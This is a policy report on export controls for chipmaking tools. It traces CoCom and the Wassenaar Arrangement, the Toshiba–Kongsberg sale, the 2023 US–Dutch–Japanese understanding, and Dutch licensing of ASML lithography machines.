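A toolmaker could try to avoid US rules by replacing the American parts in its machines. ASML has a commercial reason to consider this, because it earns more from China than from the United States. According to CSIS, China accounted for 27% of its revenue in 2025 and the United States for about 16%.

The evidence that toolmakers would do this is mostly indirect. American toolmakers' shift to factories abroad suggests that firms will rearrange production when a rule depends on something they can move. But a firm can move an assembly line more easily than it can replace a specialised component, and the firms that moved were American, not allied.

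Allied firms also face practical obstacles to removing American technology from their machines. A single irreplaceable American part can keep a machine subject to US rules. The rules can also cover a machine because American software or equipment helped to make it, so a toolmaker might have to change its suppliers' methods as well. CSIS reports that China introduced a rule in December 2025 requiring fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic firms, so a toolmaker could spend years removing American parts and then find that its Chinese customers had gone. Even so, a redesign could be under way unnoticed, because it would take a long time to show up in sales and the firm would have little reason to publicize it.

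Clayton and colleagues expect threats to push firms to develop their own supplies more than promises do, because firms that fear losing an input have a reason to replace it in advance. In their 2026 model of coercion and fragmentation, the dominant country can keep more power by committing to limits on its use, because its partners then have less reason to leave. In the simplest version, which covers financial services, every country cuts itself off completely if the dominant country makes no such commitment. That result is too extreme to use as a forecast for ASML, but ASML has the same incentive.

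The exemption that BIS gave most Dutch and Japanese exports in December 2024 works like a weak limit of this kind, since BIS can withdraw it. The MATCH Act's deadline would instead expand the use of US leverage. The case for the deadline is strongest if the next few years matter most, because allied firms could not replace American technology that quickly. If the controls have to last for decades, Washington has more reason to use its leverage sparingly.

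## From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and proposals for a smaller group

The Wassenaar Arrangement, an international body that coordinates export controls, has 42 member states, including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It keeps a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses. But Russia is also a member, and any member can block a new entry to the list. For chipmaking tools, the United States has mostly bypassed the arrangement.

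Wassenaar is a consensus regime, meaning its member governments add an item to their shared control list only if all of them agree. Each member then enforces the list under its own law. CoCom, its Cold War predecessor, worked the same way, except that members could also veto many of each other's exports.

### CoCom and the veto over exports

The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union and other communist countries. No treaty bound the members. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement" with a permanent staff of about a dozen in Paris and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Fifteen states belonged by then, including the Netherlands and Japan.

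The members kept three unpublished lists, covering nuclear goods, munitions, and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An item could go on the dual-use list because its main use was in making weapons, because it contained unique know-how that would help make them, or because the lack of it held back weapons production in communist countries, which were unlikely to catch up. EUV lithography would easily meet the last criterion if it were applied to China today.

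A CoCom member needed an exception to allow the export of a listed item to the Soviet bloc. It could decide alone on about half of the dual-use list, the less sensitive items, but needed every other member's approval for the rest.

This veto worked only if governments reported their sales. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because similar presses were available from France, and asked CoCom for an exception. French exporters had already shipped such machines without CoCom's approval. France never admitted this, so CoCom rejected the American request. The French sales resembled backfill, except that they broke the shared rules.

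CoCom had no penalties for members that ignored its controls, so the United States pressured them itself. The Battle Act of 1951 denied American aid to any country that let strategic goods go to the embargoed communist states, a serious threat while Western Europe was still rebuilding. The United States also required foreign firms to get American permission before re-exporting some American goods, or products with American parts. No other member had such a rule, and several thought it infringed their sovereignty.

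Europeans had more trade to lose than the United States did. In the early 1980s, trade with the Soviet bloc made up 1.7% of American exports but 2–6% of the total trade of the larger European countries. The United States also wanted to control far more goods than its allies did. In the late 1980s its own list had 214 categories of goods, and only 124 of them matched categories on CoCom's list.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

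CoCom's best-known failure involved machines for making submarine propellers. Around 1980, the Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring that the US Navy could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. A Soviet trading organisation, Tekmashimport, looked for machine tools that could make quieter propellers. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. The trading arm of Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned defence company, agreed to supply the computers to guide the machines.

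The parties signed five contracts in 1981. They covered four milling machines with five years of service and spare parts, the Norwegian computers and their installation, and fees for Wako Koeki. The machines had nine independently controllable axes, which let them cut very complex shapes. CoCom's rules barred their sale, so Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that it was exporting a two-axis model to an electric utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg also filed false papers. According to Wrubel, no Japanese official noticed that the machine shipped did not match the licence. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to test the machines, and engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips to install them.

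The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* puts the sale at $17 million and dates it to 1983 and 1984. Toshiba Machine also exported four smaller, five-axis machines in 1984.

Accounts differ on how Western governments found out. Japanese officials said the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office demanded money in December 1985 to keep quiet, did not get it, and wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. A Detroit newspaper made the story public in April 1987. Norway had admitted violations early that year, and Japan did so by July, after what the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* calls "several months of foot-dragging".

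The military damage is hard to judge. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion to make up for it. But Toshiba said the Soviet Union already had comparable French equipment. American officials came to believe that the smaller machines had made the submarine propellers and that the nine-axis ones had been used for aircraft carriers.

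Japan and Norway both tightened their controls. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year and raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five. It also promised to double its export control staff from 40 to 80, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. The parent company's chairman and president resigned. In March 1988 a Japanese court found Toshiba Machine and two of its executives guilty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. It also planned to increase its licensing staff by about half and to give prosecutors ten years instead of two to bring a case.

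The Reagan administration thought these reforms were the best way to prevent another such sale and tried to talk Congress out of sanctions. Congress imposed them anyway, in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of August 1988. For three years, the law banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, and barred US government agencies from buying from either firm or its parent, with some exceptions.

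Most of the reforms came before the sanctions, so the threat of sanctions may have mattered more than the sanctions themselves. Toshiba made about a tenth of its sales in the United States, and Kongsberg was developing a missile for the US Navy, which gave Washington leverage that CoCom lacked. Washington's case was also simpler than it is now, because Toshiba Machine had broken Japanese law. ASML's sales to China under a Dutch licence comply with Dutch law, so Washington has to persuade the Dutch government to change its policy.

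### How Wassenaar adds an item

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Two years later, 33 states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to a speech by the head of its secretariat (Molnár, 2026, *General Debate Statement*). Russia joined, but China has never been a member. Taiwan is not a member either, though it has adopted similar controls.

The founding rules, the Initial Elements, appear with later amendments in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Guidelines & Procedures, including the Initial Elements* (2011). They provide for regular reviews of the lists and for decisions by consensus. In practice, an item goes through four stages:

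1. A member proposes the item and a technical description of it.
2. Specialists from the member states discuss the proposal in the Experts Group, which the Netherlands currently chairs.
3. The plenary, the annual meeting of all members, adopts the item if nobody objects.
4. Each government adds the item to its own control list.

This can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, published in late 2024.

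Once an item is on the list, every member must control it, but each decides for itself which exports to allow. If the United States refuses a licence for a listed machine, Japan can approve the sale of an identical one to the same buyer. For the more sensitive dual-use items, a member that approves essentially the same transaction another member refused in the previous three years must tell the others within 60 days. The others can complain but can't stop the sale, so under these rules Japan could have licensed Toshiba's milling machines openly.

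The members also agreed that the arrangement would not be "directed against any state or group of states" and would not impede genuine civilian trade. The list therefore describes goods and names no destinations. Governments can still license the same goods differently by destination, for example by approving a lithography machine for South Korea and refusing the same model to China. But the pledge makes it awkward to propose adding a tool to the list on the grounds that China would use it to make commercial AI chips.

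Wolf and Weinstein (2022) see a basic limit in the mandates of Wassenaar and the three regimes for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological goods. These bodies deal with weapons and the goods used to make them. Wolf and Weinstein think the mandates don't extend to China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, or to the use of commercial technology in human rights abuses. Wassenaar might therefore be a poor place to agree on chip controls even if Russia were not a member.

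### What Russia has blocked since 2022

Russia has used its veto to block updates to the control list since it invaded Ukraine, another Wassenaar member, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. It has not blocked every update, but the European Commission (2025) described the changes that the international regimes agreed in 2024 as "restricted in number" because of Russia's behaviour.

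At the most recent plenary, in December 2025, the members also agreed on some changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updates to the entries for lasers, cameras and imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. The members removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The statement doesn't mention any chipmaking tools. South Korea is chairing the plenary in 2026, and the next meeting is due in Vienna in December.

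Members keep their discussions confidential, so outsiders can't check which proposals Russia stopped. Some might have failed even without Russia's objection, since the 41 other governments also had to agree, and a government with its own doubts can stay quiet while Russia objects.

The other members cannot easily remove Russia either. Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and creating one would need Russia's consent. CSIS also warned in 2024 that trying to expel Russia might drive away other members. India and Turkey both belong, and their participation is one of the arrangement's main advantages over a group of only Western countries.

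### National lists and the American licence exception

Governments can adopt the same controls without waiting for agreement at Wassenaar. The Initial Elements set a minimum, and members may add items to their national lists. In 2024 France, the United Kingdom, Canada and several others added quantum computers and advanced semiconductor technologies. American and European officials also discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" that would exclude Russia.

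The main American contribution was a rule of 6 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). It put a set of technologies under a worldwide licence requirement and created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, or IEC. If a country has adopted an equivalent control on one of these items, American exporters can generally ship that item there without a licence. BIS reviews applications for China and Russia under a presumption of denial. The items include:

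- for chips, certain dry-etching machines, EUV masks, scanning electron microscopes, and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the most advanced processors
- for quantum computing, the computers themselves and some of the very cold electronics and special materials they need
- for other industries, metal 3D printers and some aerospace technology

By late 2024 CSIS counted eleven qualifying countries, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia, though not every country qualified for every item. South Korea was not among them. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Updates Eligiblity Table for New Advanced Tech License Exception* (2024) reported that BIS had expanded the table of eligible countries within two weeks of the rule, adding Denmark, Finland and Japan for particular items.

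Several governments had acted before the exception existed. France introduced its controls in February 2024, the United Kingdom in March and Canada in June. BIS had discussed the controls with partners beforehand, so these governments may have expected some reward, but the reward was small. BIS already applied a presumption of approval to these items for Wassenaar members that are close allies of the United States, so the exception mainly saved firms paperwork and time. It also left out lithography machines, so the Netherlands could not earn it by restricting more of ASML's immersion DUV machines, the change Washington most wanted.

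The EU has also found a way to expand its controls without Russia. Its member states, as Wassenaar members, have promised to control additional items uniformly, and the Commission has used those promises to update the EU's common list since 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the latest update adds equipment for developing and inspecting EUV masks, and machines that clean wafers one at a time.

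### Proposals for a smaller group

A plurilateral control is one that a few supplier states agree on outside a consensus body such as Wassenaar. They can agree on controls case by case, as with the national lists, or set up a permanent organisation. Asia Business Daily's *US and Japan to Create 'Modern-Day CoCom'... Strengthening Checks on China* reported American and Japanese interest in a permanent group as early as January 2022.

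That May, Wolf and Weinstein published a detailed plan for a smaller group. They wanted to build on the coalition that had just restricted exports to Russia and Belarus. Members would first write down the controls they had already agreed on, then adopt a charter and quickly add a new control to show that the group worked. Wolf and Weinstein suggested starting with goods that no regime lists and that are sold to military users in countries under an arms embargo. The group would later take on harder problems, including China's technology policies.

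Each member would need legal power to control unlisted goods and to target particular countries, and would need more licensing staff and technical experts. Members would also have to harmonise their licensing policies and coordinate enforcement. Wolf and Weinstein noted that the Russia controls had, within months, produced information-sharing arrangements that would normally take years. In return, members would face fewer restrictions on trade with each other, and most American extraterritorial controls would not apply to their exports.

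Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* (2026) proposes a "CoCom 2.0" for chips. The United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan would begin with controls on chipmaking tools and later extend them to the rest of the supply chain. The essay supports the STRIDE Act, a bill advanced by a House committee in April 2026 that would require the State Department to seek common controls with allies. It presents the MATCH Act as the accompanying threat, much as the Battle Act stood behind CoCom. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests letting chip companies attend a new CoCom as observers. They know the technology best, but they would also have a strong interest in loose rules.

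A smaller group could reach consensus more easily. Suppose that every member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal. The chance that all of them accept is then:

- with 42 members: 0.95⁴² ≈ 12%
- with 6 members: 0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

A smaller group helps when the obstacle is the number of members, or one hostile member that it can exclude, but not when a government it needs is reluctant. If the Dutch government has a 30% chance of agreeing to a ban on older immersion machines, a group that includes it and decides by consensus has at most a 30% chance of adopting the ban, however few members it has. Majority voting would remove the veto, but the Dutch government seems very unlikely to join a body that could outvote it on ASML.

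The group would also have to decide whether to coordinate individual licences. If it agreed only on a list, one member could still approve a machine for SMIC after another had refused it, as under Wassenaar. A CoCom-style veto would prevent that, but it would let Washington block any sensitive Dutch or Japanese sale to China, and let The Hague and Tokyo block American ones. BIS has approved many sales to SMIC, so the United States would also give up some freedom.

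CSIS reported in 2024 that experts preferred to build on the licence exception. Each country would keep its own rules and gain easier trade with the United States wherever those rules matched American ones. This would avoid the problem of voting, but the United States would need to offer more than it did in 2024 to change Dutch policy on lithography.

### Objections to a new regime

Allied law has long been an obstacle. Many countries write Wassenaar's lists into their own laws, so abandoning the arrangement could weaken the controls they already have. According to Wolf and Weinstein, allies told American officials before 2022 that their laws let them control little beyond the items on the regimes' lists. The controls on Russia showed that allies could change those laws, but most of the new powers applied only to Russia and Belarus.

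The Dutch and Japanese governments both introduced their own licence requirements for chipmaking tools in 2023, so CSIS overstated the limits on them in 2026 when it said they cannot impose controls on items that Wassenaar doesn't cover. Its narrower point, that joining a new regime would require slow and difficult work by their legislatures, is more plausible.

European governments also worry about China's reaction. Wassenaar's neutral wording helps a government refuse a sale to China without appearing to single it out. A new group of chipmaking states would obviously be aimed at China even if its rules never mentioned the country, and European experts told CSIS that Beijing would take this as a provocation. Just Security argues that common controls would remove one source of conflict, because the United States would no longer need to apply its own law to allied machines. China introduced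 rules against such extraterritorial measures in April 2026. But it could still object to the controls themselves.

The reliability of the United States is another concern. Under a permanent regime, allies would have to change their laws, accept lost sales and risk Chinese retaliation for many years. In 2026 the White House has been seeking better relations with China while members of Congress push for tighter controls, so an ally could do all this and then see Washington relax its own rules. Some Europeans also suspect that a new regime would mainly benefit American firms.

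A new regime would also need experienced negotiators, and BIS has lost many of its own. CSIS reported in 2026 that BIS had recently restricted travel even to Wassenaar, the existing regime.

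## The 2023 understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan

Officials of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan talked in private and reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023, working outside the Wassenaar Arrangement and without forming a new group. The Netherlands and Japan then each wrote their own controls that year. The three governments never published a text of what they had agreed.

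Under an informal understanding, each government tells the others what it plans to restrict and then restricts it under its own law, but has no legal duty to the others to do so. A treaty would create that duty and would usually need parliamentary approval. A joint list, like Wassenaar's, contains items that every member promises to control. In parallel national action, governments adopt similar rules without promising each other anything.

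Outsiders can't easily distinguish an understanding between governments from parallel action, because both result in national rules. The Dutch and Japanese governments also described their rules as independent decisions. When a Dutch member of parliament asked what guaranteed that Japan would take part, Schreinemacher (2023), then the trade minister, replied that Japan decides its own policy, as the Netherlands does. She also refused to promise to withdraw the Dutch measures if Japan adopted only controls that hardly affected Japanese firms. Her Japanese counterpart, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told reporters that Japan had not coordinated its controls with the American ones, according to the BBC's *US-China chip war*.

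American officials were a little more open. "We can't talk about the deal right now," the deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, said on 31 January 2023. *U.S. official acknowledges Japan, Netherlands deal to curb chipmaking exports to China* (Alper and Shepardson, 2023) called this the most direct American acknowledgement of the deal up to then. Some officials told Allen and Benson that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the governments still had details to work out.

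### The campaign over one EUV machine

The first American requests concerned one EUV machine, worth about $150 million. In 2018 the Dutch government had licensed ASML to sell it to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reconstructs what followed, mostly from unnamed sources.

US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. American rules covered a foreign-made machine bound for China if US parts made up more than 25% of its value, but a Commerce Department audit found that the EUV machine fell short of that threshold. US officials then tried to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. The two sides held at least four rounds of talks, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House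 on 18 July, the deputy national security adviser raised the sale with Dutch officials, and the Americans gave Rutte an intelligence report on what could happen if China got the technology.

A public Dutch database confirms that ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June 2019 and that the government granted no new one in the following eight weeks. The account of the pressure comes from unnamed sources. On the record, Pompeo said only that allies should not endanger shared security interests, and the Dutch foreign ministry said licensing was a sovereign decision.

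The timing suggests that the pressure worked, but the Dutch government was also developing its own policy. *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), a letter to parliament from the Government of the Netherlands, sets out three aims for semiconductor exports that the cabinet adopted in December 2020: preventing military and other unwanted uses, avoiding unwanted strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. The cabinet therefore had reasons to restrict some exports almost two years before the October 2022 rules.

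### From the October rules to the Washington meeting

Under President Biden, American officials turned their attention to DUV machines. A Dutch member of parliament, citing a Bloomberg report, asked whether Graves had requested on 1 June 2022 a ban on sales of these older machines to China. Schreinemacher (2022), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over de nieuwe Amerikaanse wet*, replied only that the conversation was confidential. The Diplomat (2023) reported that the United States courted allies for months before October but failed to win their agreement.

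Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, explained why the United States acted before its allies joined in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), the transcript of a public event on 27 October. He said allies had repeatedly told Washington that it needed "skin in the game", so it restricted American firms first as a "down payment". He thought there was time to bring the allies in because the 11 or so types of tool on the new American list had no foreign competitors yet.

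A reporter asked Estevez how he would persuade allies to accept lost sales without compensation. He answered that China threatened them too, and that Washington would share information about the threat. He also offered to exempt countries that adopted similar controls from the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology. This offer had little immediate value to ASML or Tokyo Electron. Swanson (2023) pointed out in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* that the October version of the rule applied to chips and not to the machines that make them. The exemption would matter to toolmakers only if Washington later extended the rule to their machines.

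Estevez denied negotiating "in a coercive manner" and declined to say whether he had set allies a deadline. But he called the rule a tool that the United States would use when it had to, so Dutch and Japanese officials could infer a threat.

Progress in the talks initially stalled after the United States acted alone, according to AJOT's *US tech battle with China is supported by allies and foreign firms*, and in November Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told companies to expect another six to nine months. On television she was more confident, predicting that Japan and the Netherlands would "follow our lead". Free Malaysia Today's *US pressures Japan and Netherlands over China chip curbs* (2022) noted that this was apparently the first time a senior US official had named the two countries.

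On 12 December 2022, Bloomberg reported from unnamed sources that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed in principle. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, would say only that he was pleased with the discussions, and Nishimura confirmed that he had talked to Raimondo about export controls, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. consults with Japan, Netherlands on chip restrictions* (2022). On 20 December, Schreinemacher and Hoekstra (2022), the Dutch trade and foreign ministers, told parliament that no change of policy was under way. Both accounts could be true if the Dutch cabinet had accepted the general idea but had not yet decided on any rule.

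In January 2023 Biden met Rutte and the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, separately to press for tighter controls. Sullivan then led talks with Dutch and Japanese officials in Washington on 27 January. The White House confirmed the talks but would not say whether they had produced a deal, so *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023) relied on an unnamed source for its report of an agreement. ASML said it knew no details. On 14 February Nishimura still said that Japan had not decided to tighten its controls, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023).

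The Dutch government announced its plans on 8 March in a letter to parliament, *Wapenexportbeleid* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). The letter's closest reference to the understanding was a statement that talks with "international partners" had also shown the need for more national controls. It did not name China or ASML. Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking tool on 31 March. Both countries' rules were in force by September, so Raimondo's private estimate of six to nine months was nearly right.

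### What the three governments agreed

Most of the reported terms come from unnamed sources or from inference, and later national rules confirm only some of them.

| Reported or suspected term | Evidence in early 2023 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on advanced lithography machines | Unnamed sources told Allen and Benson; one told Swanson that the deal covered at least some DUV machines | Both countries put immersion DUV machines on their lists |
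| No backfilling of the tools that US firms could no longer sell | Unnamed sources told Allen and Benson | The Netherlands added deposition tools and Japan added cleaning tools, among others |
| Refusal of most licences for Chinese-owned fabs | Allen and Benson inferred it from the American rules | The Dutch government says it judges each application separately |
| Limits on components and technical help | Allen and Benson thought components likely and help more speculative | Both countries still allowed servicing in 2026, according to ChinaTalk |

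Before the Dutch announced their lithography threshold, Allen and Benson concluded that it would fall at immersion DUV, and the March letter largely matched this. The Wassenaar list covered machines that used a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, or that could print features of 45 nm or less by a formula that ignored multiple patterning. In practice that meant EUV machines, which the Dutch already kept from China, so a new deal had to go further. In 2021, a US government commission on AI had recommended that the three countries presumptively deny China both EUV and immersion DUV machines.

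The row on licences is harder to settle. Allen and Benson pointed out that the Netherlands could change its policy from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing anything, so its public statements would not show which policy it was applying.

### Was the secrecy worth it?

The secrecy is usually explained as a way to make Chinese retaliation less likely. The Netherlands had a lot to lose. Schreinemacher (2023) put its trade with China at €73 billion in 2021. Still, secrecy didn't hide the purpose of the controls. China condemned Japan's list on the day it came out, according to AFP's *Japan unveils export control plans for chip equipment* (2023), although the Japanese ministry had mentioned neither China nor the United States. The lack of a joint document may have helped in a smaller way, by letting the Dutch and Japanese governments deny that they were following American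 orders.

Avoiding a parliamentary vote was a good reason to keep the deal informal but a weak reason to keep it secret. The Dutch cabinet, which had a thin majority, could introduce its controls by ministerial order under existing law whether or not it announced the deal. Members of parliament received confidential briefings in December 2022 and March 2023, but they couldn't use what they heard in a public debate.

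Informality made the agreement quick. The Washington meeting took place sixteen weeks after the October rules, and formally negotiating a common list and servicing would probably have taken much longer. The United States also gave its allies time to write their rules, which made joining easier but left Chinese fabs months to stockpile.

To reach the understanding, the United States accepted a looser set of controls. In WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*, the trade lawyer Clete Willems warned of a "Pyrrhic victory". He doubted the allies would copy the American controls on people, end uses and re-exports from third countries, and thought only full parity would be fair to American firms.

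The lack of a public text also makes it hard to settle complaints. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor at BIS, told Congress that other countries were undermining US controls by backfilling, according to *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025). He also threatened that the United States would act alone. By 2026 many in Congress thought the allies had failed to keep their commitments, ChinaTalk reported. The Dutch and Japanese governments may have done everything they promised in 2023, but nobody outside the three governments can check. Many of BIS's negotiators have left, so it too may be less sure of what the allies promised.

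### The follow-up requests of 2024

Less than a year after the understanding was reached, US officials asked ASML directly to cancel some shipments of DUV machines to China, unnamed sources told Bloomberg. The Dutch government had approved these sales, and the request came weeks before the last Dutch licences for the machines ended in January 2024. ASML cancelled the shipments, according to Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*.

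By April 2024 the Biden administration was reportedly urging the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing machines they had sold before the controls (Fortune, *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines*, 2024). American toolmakers already faced such a ban. The request suggests that the 2023 understanding either left out servicing or was vague about it.

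The Dutch government responded in September 2024 by requiring licences for more machines. It stressed that it would judge applications case by case and that this was "not an export ban", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). In January 2025 it announced that some measuring and inspection equipment would also need licences from April. That January, Prime Minister Dick Schoof said that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from President Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025).

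Japan's response is harder to trace. By 2026 it had not stopped its firms from servicing tools in Chinese fabs, so the United States had made no more progress on this point with Japan than with the Netherlands. In August 2024 two members of Congress from California, where the three big American toolmakers have their headquarters, complained that Dutch, Japanese and South Korean controls still did not match American ones (Lofgren and Padilla 2024).

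### Why South Korea was not a party

South Korean firms make chipmaking tools and components, but none is among the five largest toolmakers. Allen and Benson called South Korea a small but sophisticated producer and argued that both it and Germany, which makes key components, needed to join. ASML and Tokyo Electron could have undone the American controls much sooner than South Korean firms could, which probably explains why Washington dealt with the Dutch and Japanese governments first.

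South Korea's absence still mattered to the others. The Dutch and Japanese governments worried that foreign competitors would replace their firms in China, Benson told Swanson, and Japanese officials were waiting to see what South Korea and the EU would do. South Korean toolmakers could make the sales that Japanese firms lost. The Dutch government was discussing export controls with Seoul in late 2022.

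South Korea's urgent concern was whether Samsung and SK Hynix could keep running their fabs in China. BIS had given them one-year permissions to keep buying American tools after October 2022. In February 2023 Estevez said that Washington would probably cap how advanced their production in China could become. The Korea Times (2023) reported that when Graves visited Seoul that September, he promised to do everything possible to let the companies continue their business. The clearest American request to South Korea in this period was therefore to accept limits on its chipmakers' Chinese fabs. South Korea also had good reason to avoid publicly joining controls that China resented, because it was trying to protect those fabs.

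South Korean officials mostly judged the new controls by their effect on South Korean companies. When Japan published its list, South Korea's trade ministry expected little impact on those companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Strengthens Semiconductor Equipment Export Restrictions*. In December 2024, four days after the United States announced wider controls on chipmaking tools, the ministry called South Korean toolmakers to a meeting in Seoul to discuss how to respond, Asia Business Daily reported.

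## Dutch licensing of ASML machines and the limits of EU authority

The Dutch government carried out its side of the 2023 understanding by requiring export licences for more of ASML's machines. Most of the legal framework comes from EU law, but the Dutch government decides each application.

ASML's EUV machines already needed a licence because they were on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, which the EU copies into its own. The Dutch government could therefore stop the 2019 sale without writing a new rule. ASML's licence expired unused that June, and its application for another was still pending in January 2020, Reuters reported. Immersion DUV machines were on neither list, so restricting them required new law.

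### The regulation of September 2023

In March 2023 the Dutch government told parliament that it would propose new controls at Wassenaar but expected little progress, because Russia could block them. It drew up a national list at the same time. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) requires companies to get the trade minister's permission before exporting the listed tools, software and technology from the Netherlands. The minister signed the regulation, which appears in the Staatscourant, the Dutch official gazette, on 23 June, and it took effect on 1 September.

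An immersion machine needs a licence under this regulation if it meets two tests. The first is that its finest printable detail is 45 nm or less when the factor k1 in the standard lithography formula is set at 0.25, its theoretical minimum. The best immersion machines reach 36 nm. Wassenaar used the same limit with a k1 of 0.35, which puts those machines at about 50 nm, so it did not cover them. The Dutch rule still does not cover machines that work without water, because their figure is at least 48 nm.

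The second test concerns overlay, meaning how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one already printed on the wafer. The 2023 limit was 1.50 nm or less. Overlay matters because multiple patterning builds one fine pattern out of several coarse ones. For example, a fab might make 18 nm lines with 18 nm gaps by printing every second line in a separate exposure. If the second exposure lands 1.5 nm off, the gaps alternate between 19.5 and 16.5 nm. An error of 2.4 nm makes them alternate between 20.4 and 15.6 nm, and more of the chips are likely to fail.

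ASML's immersion machines all print about equally fine detail in one exposure, but the newer ones align layers more accurately. The overlay limit therefore covered the NXT:2000i and later models but not the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The regulation also covered some deposition tools and EUV pellicles, the thin films that protect EUV masks from dust. Officials expected an initial 24 licence applications, then about 20 a year.

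### How officials judge an application

The exporter applies to Dutch customs for a licence and names the final destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the buyer will do with the machine. The minister or state secretary for foreign trade then decides, or officials do so on their behalf. The foreign ministry told Nieuwsuur (2025), a Dutch current-affairs programme, that the level of approval depends on the type of application and the destination.

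Officials consider what the machine can do, who will use it and where it is going. They weigh these against the three aims that the cabinet adopted in December 2020, using public sources and reports from the two Dutch intelligence services. The Dutch government told parliament in 2022 that the way it weighs the aims can change over time, so it can become stricter without changing the published rules.

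Those rules do not name any country, so a machine for Taiwan needs a licence just as one for China does. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21)* (2023), written answers to the lower house of parliament, Schreinemacher explained that the risk differs between sales to the same country, so officials have to assess each one. Destination is one of the factors they consider, which makes the policy much less neutral about which exporters get a licence than about which exports need one.

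The member who asked the question thought a clear line would work better, since case-by-case decisions might let machines end up in the wrong place. Schreinemacher replied that officials can refuse a licence if they have serious doubts about the end user. She added that buyers cannot easily move such large and complex machines, and that staff from the Netherlands always help to install them. This is a good answer to the worry about resale through a third country, but it is less reassuring about a fab that keeps the machine where ASML installed it and uses it to make more advanced chips than it declared.

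The minister can also revoke a licence if the exporter gave wrong or incomplete information or broke the licence conditions, or if national foreign and security policy calls for it, even without any wrongdoing.

### The licence revoked at the end of 2023

ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), published on 1 January, announced that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of a licence covering 2023 shipments of NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines. A small number of Chinese customers lost deliveries. DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) reported that the machines cost €80–90 million each and cited a Bloomberg report that the government had acted under American pressure.

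The revocation ended shipments of these machines to China a few weeks early at most, because ASML's licences were about to run out. DutchNews called the timing odd because it said a formal ban was starting on 1 January anyway, but the regulation only required a licence and had done so since September.

A member of parliament asked what had changed since the government granted the licence, and whether Washington had requested the revocation. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk (Nieuw Sociaal Contract)* (2024), Geoffrey van Leeuwen, by then the trade minister, declined to discuss individual licences or talks with allies. He said only that a risk assessment can lead the government to revise an earlier decision. The official record therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Bloomberg's account.

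Van Leeuwen disclosed that the government had granted a few licences for China since September 2023. One licence can cover several shipments, so these could still allow the export of many machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in January 2024 that the company did not expect to get licences that year to ship the NXT:2000i or later models to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024).

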